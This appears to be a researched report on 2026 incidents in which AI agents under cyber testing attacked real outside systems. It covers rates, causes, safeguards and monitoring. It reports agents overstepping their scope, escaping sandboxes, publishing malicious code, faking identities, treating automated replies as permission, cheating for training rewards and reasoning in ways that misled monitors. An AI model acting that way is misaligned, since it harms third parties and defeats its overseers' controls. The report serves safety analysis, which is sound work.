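| Case | Internet access intended? | Scope stated? | Number of agents | Harm | Who noticed |
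|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No | No | One | 15 systems installed malicious package; agent entered one company's database | Anthropic, in July |
| Opus 4.7 | No | No | One in each of four runs | User data copied, account deleted | Anthropic, in July |
| Anthropic's research model | No | No | One | One company's files copied | Anthropic, in July |
| Early Opus 4.6 | No | No | One | Administrator access, one person's data read | Anthropic, in August |
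| AISI's test | Yes | Only in part | Several, some using what others had left | None found | AISI's security team, within three days |
| Meta | No | Unclear | Unclear | Break-in at one company, systems reportedly altered | Probably Irregular, in July |
| Google | No | Unclear | Unclear | Break-ins at three companies, reportedly nothing taken | Probably Irregular, in July |
| Medicare portal | Probably, for research | Unclear | Apparently one | Non-public files accessed | OpenAI, in August |

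Ciaran Martin, the former NCSC head, objected to treating such incidents as alike. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox, whereas Anthropic's and Meta's models were put online by mistake and AISI deliberately gave its agents access. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored", he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The table broadly supports him. AISI's security staff were at least watching network traffic, and they noticed the problem within days, while the others took weeks or months. But monitoring isn't enough if nobody acts on it. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

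None of the victims in the table seems to have alerted the developer, although the software maintainer did recognise the malicious code. Unless a developer keeps and searches records of what its agents do, an attack of this kind could easily remain unknown.

### How often it happens

The published figures give very different rates:

| Runs or transcripts counted | With an attack or other unsanctioned action | Rate |
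|---|---|---|
| 481 million Anthropic transcripts | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| 9.2 million of those, with signs of internet access | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 141,006 Anthropic cyber runs in the first search | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 122 AISI runs | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 43 AISI runs with Mythos 5 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

Counting incidents gives a rate of one in 47,000, half the rate in the third row, because four of the six runs attacked the same company.

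AISI's rate for all its runs is about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's first search, but AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which the agent got into someone's system. AISI's agents also all had open internet access and a difficult task, whereas many of Anthropic's runs may have had no working connection, or a task that the agent could finish without internet access.

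A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that only 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had a usable connection, and that the agent got stuck in 5% of those. Agents would then have had both a reason and a way to reach outside systems in about 70 runs. Six attacks in 70 runs would be a rate of about 9%, close to AISI's 8%.

Some evidence supports the assumption that agents are more dangerous when they are stuck. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent turned to outside systems after failing to find the flag or losing access to its target. Most of the activity before the attack on Hugging Face also came from stuck agents. But being stuck can't be the whole explanation, since AISI says some of its agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

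Meta's, Google's and Anthropic's cases also aren't independent. They all involve Irregular's tests and much the same misconfiguration, so eight break-ins at companies or other organisations may reflect one mistake. The published accounts don't name most of the victims, and different cases could involve the same one. These cases are better evidence of what agents may do when testers leave a connection open than of how often testers do so.

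None of these figures shows how often agents attack outside systems in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to do so when nobody has told them to attack anything. It found no comparable incident outside cyber tests in a wider search, but that search covered mainly internal training and testing, not customers' work. The Medicare case shows that an agent with a harmless task can attack an outside system. A useful estimate of the rate would require knowing how many similar tasks ended without an attack, which OpenAI hasn't published, and how often the agents had internet access and could not finish their work by permitted means.

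## Were the accidents setup errors or faults in the models?

The published evidence points to both setup errors and faults in the models. In the best-documented cases, testers made a mistake that let an agent reach an outside system, and the agent then attacked it despite signs that it shouldn't. People disagree about which cause matters more.

### The case for each explanation

Suppose the agent that reaches the garden centres' real web shop through an open sandbox sees new customer orders arriving and attacks anyway. The testers made a mistake, but a careful human who saw those orders would have stopped to ask.

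If the accidents were setup errors, the testers were to blame. They told the agents to hack, switched off the cyber safeguards and gave some of them impossible tasks. Anthropic's instructions didn't state the scope and wrongly said there was no internet access, so an agent that reached a website had some reason to think the site was part of the exercise. Above all, a properly isolated agent can't attack outsiders, and Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked.

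The setup also affects how agents behave. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to measure how often agents attack the systems around them while doing ExploitGym tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and software that customers get, rather than the sparser instructions OpenAI uses in research.

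The argument that the models were at fault starts with what the agents knew. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be wrong, then published it there. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it attacked was real. OpenAI's agents had clearer limits than Anthropic's, because their instructions warned that any approach other than the intended one would fail. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their scope. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

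### Two causes of one event

The explanations are compatible, because an accidental attack of this kind needs both an opening and an agent that uses it:

$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{agent uses it} \mid \text{opening})$$

The probability of an accidental attack is the probability of an opening, meaning a mistake that lets an agent reach a system it shouldn't, multiplied by the probability that the agent uses the opening to attack. If either probability is zero, there is no attack. Asking what percentage of an attack was due to the setup therefore makes no more sense than asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

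The following invented figures show how many attacks 100,000 test runs would produce:

| | Agent attacks in 80% of openings | Agent attacks in 30% of openings |
|---|---|---|
| One opening per 1,000 runs | 80 | 30 |
| One opening per 10,000 runs | 8 | 3 |

Testing agents in a well-built setup would help show whether the setup alone was to blame. If it was, the agents should keep to their task. If the models were also at fault, agents will keep trying to get out of a sealed sandbox, even during tasks unrelated to hacking, and attacks will start again the next time someone leaves a connection open. A sound model in a faulty setup should stop when it notices that a target is real. Google's Gemini did this at three companies, but only after breaking in.

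### How Anthropic changed its mind

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July, it called them closer to operational failures. Its agents seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. In September the company revised that judgement, writing that it should have "avoided making such strong claims" based on the models' stated beliefs.

Anthropic now described two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which an agent interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could harm others. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both. In an earlier business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic considers the incidents severe cases of these known faults. It found no agent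 that pursued a goal beyond its task or hid what it had done.

The new assessment reflects worse on Anthropic's products than the old one, which makes it more credible. But Anthropic was still judging its own models. It also used AI models to classify much of the evidence, and its staff could not check all of the classifications. It applied four methods to the three incidents from July and has examined the January incident in less depth.

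### Rereading the chain of thought

Anthropic compared what Mythos 5 wrote about the evidence during the incident with how fresh copies of the model judged each piece on its own. The fresh copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly did so for only 1%, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest. The gap was smaller for the internal research model. While it was testing whether the internet was real, it read 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for fresh copies.

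This comparison probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies saw each piece of evidence without its context, whereas Mythos 5 had good reason to doubt what it saw, because its instructions said it had no internet access. Suppose those instructions made it 99% sure that it was in a simulation, and that each new piece of evidence was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent pieces, an unbiased agent should think it is more likely to be on the real internet (2^7 = 128, which is more than 99). After 20, it should put the odds at about 10,000 to 1 in favor of the real internet, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions.

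The pieces of evidence weren't independent, though, since a thorough simulation would imitate all of them at once. Testing the surroundings would have been the best way to find out whether they were simulated. The research model did this and drew the wrong conclusion, while Mythos 5 never tested them systematically.

The chain of thought may also leave out what drives a model's actions, so this method can't show whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote.

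### Questioning the agents

Anthropic also cut the transcripts off at various points and asked the models about their situation. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish its package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in almost nine out of ten answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise.

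In some answers, Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of harm, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one case, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, and when challenged it lowered the estimate to 1–2% instead of stopping.

The wording of a question can change the answer. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation to attack the real company. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not. It may have known this all along, or it may have just agreed with a pointed question.

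### Rerunning the incidents with different evidence

Anthropic reran the models from chosen points after changing what they had seen. This shows what affects an agent's behaviour without relying on the agent's own explanation of it.

Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. Telling the model plainly that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

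Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It already thought the company was real, so further proof made little difference, but evidence that it lacked permission did:

| Evidence added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
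| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that it had permission, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of reruns. Clear instructions about scope might well have prevented its attack. Mythos 5 is more worrying because it could acknowledge that a target might be real and still carry on with the attack.

Direct instructions worked on Mythos 5 too, but the effect faded. A reminder of its scope stopped it in 90% of reruns when given immediately before its next decision, and in 40% when given three turns earlier. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two cases. An agent may be harder to stop once it has started on a harmful course, so these results don't show that instructions given at the start would fade as quickly.

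Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had called off its attack on a real company, and the model called off the attack again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would need more than 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped, but if it tends to repeat its decisions, it might never stop.

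Each rerun started from a record that contained the agent's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. In the longer reruns, another AI model invented the results of the agent's actions.

### Examining internal activations

The fourth method uses an Anthropic tool that translates activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, into ordinary language. Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real.

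This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down, but the tool sometimes produces false descriptions. The figure would be easier to interpret if Anthropic had also reported how often the tool produces such descriptions when an agent really is in a simulation. The tool also found signs of rationalisation in 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 said it was doing no harm. Anthropic points out that the model was writing out a justification in those answers, so the tool may only have described the text.

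Together, the methods give good evidence of recklessness and fairly good evidence of biased reasoning. The evidence that Mythos 5 knew the truth and misrepresented it is weak, and Anthropic does not claim that it did.

### Replications

Anthropic next built simulations to see whether the behaviour would recur. In one, the agent could solve its hacking task only by going outside its scope. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. In another, agents had ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing the sandbox or breaking out of it.

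| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the hacking task. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved on it, as Anthropic says, but both did worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The results for ordinary tasks show a clearer improvement. They are also evidence against the idea that agents overstep only because testers tell them to hack.

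An automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in normal tests. In every run with a severely harmful action, the agent had also said, correctly, that its surroundings or the people it dealt with were fake. This is little reassurance that such agents wouldn't harm outsiders, because Mythos 5 had said the same thing while it was on the real internet.

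### Two different results for Astra

OpenAI tested its models on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a second flag hidden in a decoy system outside the agent's assignment. It reported on 1 September that, with the cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test.

According to OpenAI's system card, Astra solved only 1.3% of the tasks, so it nearly always failed without using the decoys to cheat. OpenAI says it had not built training tasks to target this test, although it had penalised cheating in other tasks. But the test used only two kinds of decoy. Astra also often reasoned about whether its task was deliberately impossible, so it may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

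AISI got a different result, which the system card also reports. AISI simulated difficult hacking tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been enabled by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside its scope to attack simulated open-source projects, sometimes using fake identities. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

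This supports both explanations. Clearer instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30, which fits the setup explanation, but an agent that respected the evident purpose of its task would not have needed them. Astra often tried to ask for permission, yet it sometimes went ahead after only automated replies, including some it had recognised as automated. Gooding observes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that asking for permission offers little protection if an agent accepts an automated reply as approval.

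*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI trained away particular kinds of misbehaviour but left the underlying misalignment in place. One of its arguments is that minor misbehaviour was about as common in Astra as in Sol when OpenAI simulated its own staff's programming work. The system card contradicts this, reporting that OpenAI's monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's, and that Astra had about half as many serious flags as Sol.

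The contrast between the decoy test and AISI's test is better evidence for the critic's view, because OpenAI modelled the decoys on an incident it already knew about. But without a result for Sol on AISI's test, we can't tell whether Astra's 12% is an improvement. Astra also sometimes noticed that AISI's environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

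### Impossible tasks and training rewards

An impossible task is the most obvious possible cause. Stuck agents produced most of the activity on OpenAI's message board, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to work were more likely to join it. Anthropic also has experimental evidence. In the original run, its research model had no way to give up without penalty. When Anthropic gave it one, the model always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had gone.

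Even so, an impossible task is neither necessary nor sufficient for this behaviour. Some agents AISI tested in July overstepped when their task was solvable, and Astra failed nearly all the decoy tasks without attacking a decoy.

An agent's response to being stuck may depend on what its training rewarded. OpenAI found that the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, the agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the software didn't allow this. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

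Both cheating and this kind of probing became more common during training. That fits the idea that the model learned to overstep from its rewards, but a model that becomes more capable in training will also find more ways to cheat.

Anthropic tested the link more directly by building a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight released models it tried carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encouraged cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. Training can therefore produce this behaviour, although the experiment doesn't show how much cheating during training it takes.

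Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. Mild biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–3% of the model's training episodes and did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one with tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and one without. Staff found the version without these tasks more useful, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5, a decision it now considers a mistake.

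In a later experiment, Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A partly trained version of Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2 and the finished model about 4.1. A version trained from the same starting point with more of the missing kind of task averaged about 2.8.

These findings make it harder to separate setup errors from faults in the models. OpenAI unintentionally gave its agents impossible tasks during training. If a faulty task rewards an agent for getting round an obstacle, the setup error causes a fault in the finished model.

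### What would settle the question

METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents could help answer this question, because METR also has access to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents happened. If it finds that agents often tried to overstep and failed, that would strengthen the case that the models were at fault. If agents overstepped only when the setup was faulty in several ways at once, better test design would remove more of the danger. METR can also examine the January incident in more depth than Anthropic has.

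A controlled experiment would better distinguish setup errors from faults in the models. Testers could vary whether the task is solvable, whether the instructions state the scope and whether the agent has a permitted way to give up, then run the same models under all eight combinations. A model that oversteps even when the task is solvable, the scope is clear and giving up is allowed has a fault that better tests won't fix. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a model oversteps less than once in 1,000 runs under those conditions.

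The agents would also need a real target, because an agent that calls a simulated target simulated is correct. Testers could put their own decoy system on the real internet and block access to everything else. An agent that attacked the decoy would be attacking a real system outside its scope, without harming anyone else.

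## Can safeguards stop deliberate and accidental attacks?

Safeguards make a company's AI models harder to misuse, but they can't reliably stop a persistent attacker, and they don't affect one who runs an open-weight model on a private machine. Safeguards against accidental attacks have improved since the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI took 12 days to realise that its agents had attacked another company. In September, an agent got onto the internet and OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed.

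Deliberate and accidental attacks need different safeguards. A model can refuse a criminal's request, but an agent may exceed its scope while carrying out a request it had no reason to refuse.

| Measure | Against deliberate attacks | Against accidental attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Helps | Little use if the task is innocent |
| Filters that detect hacking | Helps | Helps, but testers switch them off for cyber tests |
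| Account checks and reserved access | Helps | No effect |
| Isolation from the internet | No effect | Helps |
| Stated scope and solvable tasks | No effect | Helps |
| Live monitoring and quick shutdown | Helps if the model runs on the developer's computers | Helps |

A pause in training addresses neither danger by itself, but it gives a developer time to put other measures in place.

### Refusals and repeated attempts

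OpenAI tested whether its models would refuse attempts to bypass their safeguards and get forbidden hacking help. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra failed to refuse 8.5%, about a fifth of Sol's 41%.

An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt has an independent chance *s* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

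$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99% |

If attempts were independent, a model would have to refuse about 99.95% of them to hold someone with 100 attempts to a 5% chance of success. But real attempts aren't independent. Astra may refuse some kinds of request every time and others only rarely, in which case many attackers would never succeed and a few would succeed on most attempts. The average refusal rate doesn't show whether this is the case.

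Developers can limit the number of attempts by closing accounts. If each refusal carried a 20% chance that the developer closes the account, an attacker using Astra would have about a 32% chance of succeeding before losing the account, or 68% with three accounts. Closing accounts is therefore more effective when it is harder to get another one.

OpenAI also runs filters on its released models and applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers risky. Filters are more likely to catch a long attack because they have many chances to detect it. When Anthropic ran its newer models' filters over the records of the three incidents it disclosed in July, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each. One flag is enough to end a session. If each turn had an independent 40% chance of being flagged, an attack would get through ten turns without a flag only 0.6% of the time. But the agents in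 those incidents weren't trying to evade a filter, whereas a criminal would be.

OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Choosing users carefully reduces deliberate misuse but not accidents, which may become more common if those users get a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. On 31 August, Anthropic was still preparing safety practices for them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

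### Open models, resold access and honest users

None of these measures applies to an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer. Because such models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, restrictions on closed models mainly delay attackers. They may not even delay those who can manage with less capable models. OpenAI accepts in its cybersecurity action plan that malicious groups can do real harm without the most advanced models.

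Resold or stolen access is a smaller gap in the safeguards. An attacker who buys access from an illegal reseller, or uses a stolen key, still faces the model's refusals and filters. But account checks vet the account holder instead of the attacker, and closing the account may cut off an innocent customer while the attacker moves to another account.

Stricter safeguards also hinder honest security work, because defenders need to examine the same flaws and malicious programs that attackers use. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on the company. OpenAI concedes that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

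This is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 security requests is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and 1,998 legitimate ones, about 21 times as many.

### Isolation and clear limits

Before July, Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence in its cyber tests, the setup of the test environment. After its incidents, it paused outside organisations' cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It restarted the tests under new rules, which it asks all outside testers to follow when an unreleased model has reduced cyber safeguards.

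These tests now run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each one. They should first have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, and report any weakness it finds. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, state which targets and actions are in scope, and run a live monitor that has been given the scope and can end the test.

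Testers should tell an agent not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no internet access. Anthropic's agents had been told, falsely, that they had no access, and AISI's results with Astra suggest that an explicit ban prevents most attacks on outsiders.

Mistakes in the setup are common enough that rules about isolation won't prevent them all. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found several faulty sandboxes that models had exploited, though none of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it also found problems in more than 10% of its training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Human reviewers had approved some faulty environments after automated checks flagged them.

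Isolation also makes a test less like a real attack. On AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, agents couldn't look things up online. In ordinary use, isolation is rarely possible because many customers want agents that can go online. For those agents, safety depends more on monitoring and on how the model behaves.

### Replaying old incidents

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its three main incidents:

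| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitors for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber filters from Claude Fable 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reviews records afterwards | Missed | Caught | Caught |

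The instructions described a hacking exercise, so the filters would have ended each test almost immediately. Testers therefore can't leave the filters on. Auto mode checks whether an action is both dangerous and unwanted, so it allows intended hacking exercises. Anthropic thinks the research model's attack looked too much like one.

The offline monitor missed the incident that worries Anthropic most. It treated the internet as simulated because Mythos 5's chain of thought repeatedly described it that way. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions, compared with about 50% when Anthropic removed the chain of thought. That 1% is still about 19 of 1,881 actions, but those flags would hardly stand out if the monitor flagged harmless actions at a similar rate.

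This failure matters for any defence with several layers. If an agent attacks in 30 out of 100,000 runs and a monitor independently misses 5% of attacks, the monitor will miss one or two of the 30 on average. But the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to attack also misled the monitor, so the two layers failed together. In cases like this, the monitor might miss nearly every attack.

OpenAI similarly believes, based on tests after the Hugging Face attack, that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented it. This is plausible, since the agents had instructions to build exploits, which those safeguards are meant to block. This gives some reassurance about customers' agents, but none about tests run without the safeguards.

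Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents and knew what they had to catch, so their success in the replay is weak evidence. The results for auto mode and the Fable 5 filters are better evidence because Anthropic did not design either for this kind of failure. Even so, catching three incidents out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time. Most of the replay also used fixed records, which can't show how a live agent would react to being blocked. In a limited number of reruns with auto mode, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after being blocked, and auto mode blocked it again.

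The developer also decides which misses matter. In another replay, OpenAI tested new monitors on a small set of past cases in which a model had misbehaved while working inside the company. The monitors caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of those misses, a model's failed attempt to get into other employees' machines, looks more serious after the summer's incidents.

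Failures in such tests are more informative than successes. A monitor that misses a known attack needs work, whatever its other results. Anthropic also had little to gain from reporting that its monitor had missed the worst attack. Successes on new incidents would be better evidence that a monitor works. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company now also evaluates its monitors with simulated attacks and audits of its current internal activity.

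### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. It also isolated risky work more strictly, so that a break-in at one point should not be enough to reach the internet.

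Under the new rules, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before these rules, staff traced a security alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in a supposedly offline training run reached the internet and contacted a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI had written a safety case for this work, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk was acceptable. According to the company's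 report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The first assumption was wrong, though the monitors did notice.

OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to start a new run rather than resume training the model involved. The company expects to have to pause again, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

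EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI has adopted since then. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and monitors everything its most capable research models do. If one gets online, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A program called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the most capable research models also stop if Control Room becomes unavailable. That should make a repeat of the failed shutdown less likely.

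The 35 seconds begin only when a person or system gives the shutdown order. If the roughly 17,600 recorded actions in the attack on Hugging Face all took place during the two and a half days that agents spent inside its network, they averaged about 4.9 a minute. At that rate, agents could take about 820 actions in the 168 minutes that the September run continued. If detection took as long as it did in September but the shutdown then worked, they could take about 90. A quick shutdown would therefore limit the damage, but 90 actions could still include a serious break-in.

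OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found several weaknesses, including ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. A stronger model may find weaknesses that these models missed, and OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to escape.

A model must now pass a safety review before staff can use it, and another before its public release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that developers should have to produce safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation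 or nuclear power.

### Investigators from outside

Outside investigations can correct a developer's explanation of an attack before the developer relies on it, though they can't stop an attack under way. OpenAI first said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that the more important motive was learning how the scorer worked. If OpenAI had responded only by protecting the solutions, it would not have addressed that motive.

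METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. Its May 2026 report had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

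The investigators at OpenAI had much less access than this. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It lasts eight weeks, or longer if both agree, and allows staff to share confidential information. Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but that promise is weaker than a right to extend the agreement.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and developers may not wait that long. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on 26 August. Two days later, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused.

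## Can defenders keep up, and how much harm could an attack do?

AI has made software flaws much cheaper to find, and the largest software makers are fixing them at record rates. Many organisations install those fixes slowly or never, so some defenders are keeping up while others are falling further behind. Cyberattacks caused billions of dollars in damage before AI agents existed, and agents could make such attacks more frequent. There is much less evidence that an attack by agents could cause a catastrophe.

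### Why each side might gain more

Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that AI favours attackers for now because a failed attempt does them little harm, while a defender's mistake can shut down a live system. Martin reports that the NCSC has published a framework for judging whether to automate a defensive action, based on how far the action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, and how predictable and reversible the result would be. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports, and says organisations can't yet rely on agents to defend their networks.

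Defenders can search their own code before anyone attacks it, and one fix removes a flaw from every copy of the program that gets the update. Attackers can lose a large investment when a flaw is fixed. According to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), an exploit for a browser zero-day can cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, and earlier RAND research found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years.

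The NCSC's annual review, published six weeks after Chismon's warning, predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, though they will have to invest to realise that advantage. Chismon's argument is weaker for finding flaws than for fighting intruders. A defender searching a copy of its code can test whether a flaw is real, and a false alarm wastes time but doesn't shut anything down. Defenders can therefore use AI to find flaws almost as freely as attackers can, and they have made their most visible progress in this area.

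### Hundreds of flaws at a time

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla fix 22 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In April 2026 Mozilla released another version with fixes for 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that the company had never expected to eliminate exploits, only to make them too expensive for most attackers. An attacker could spend months of skilled work looking for a single flaw, but Mozilla could not search that hard everywhere. Mozilla thinks that making flaws cheap to find removes this advantage and that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

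The number 271 doesn't measure how dangerous the flaws were, because Mozilla did not disclose their severity and not every vulnerability leads to a working exploit. Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That is true of any one version, but programmers keep adding code. Suppose each new version adds *a* flaws, and a search before release finds and fixes a fraction *d* of all the flaws present. The number left after each search settles at

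$$L = \frac{a(1-d)}{d}$$

Suppose each new version of a program adds 50 flaws, and the maker searches the whole program before each release and fixes what it finds. Flaws the search misses carry over to the next version. If each search finds half the flaws present, the number left in the released program levels off at about 50. If it finds 90%, the number levels off at about six. An attacker with a 10% chance of finding any given flaw would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 50, but a 47% chance with six. The real chance may be lower, since an attacker with a similar model would tend to miss the same flaws as the maker. But a better model could find flaws that both had missed, so the maker has to repeat the search whenever models improve.

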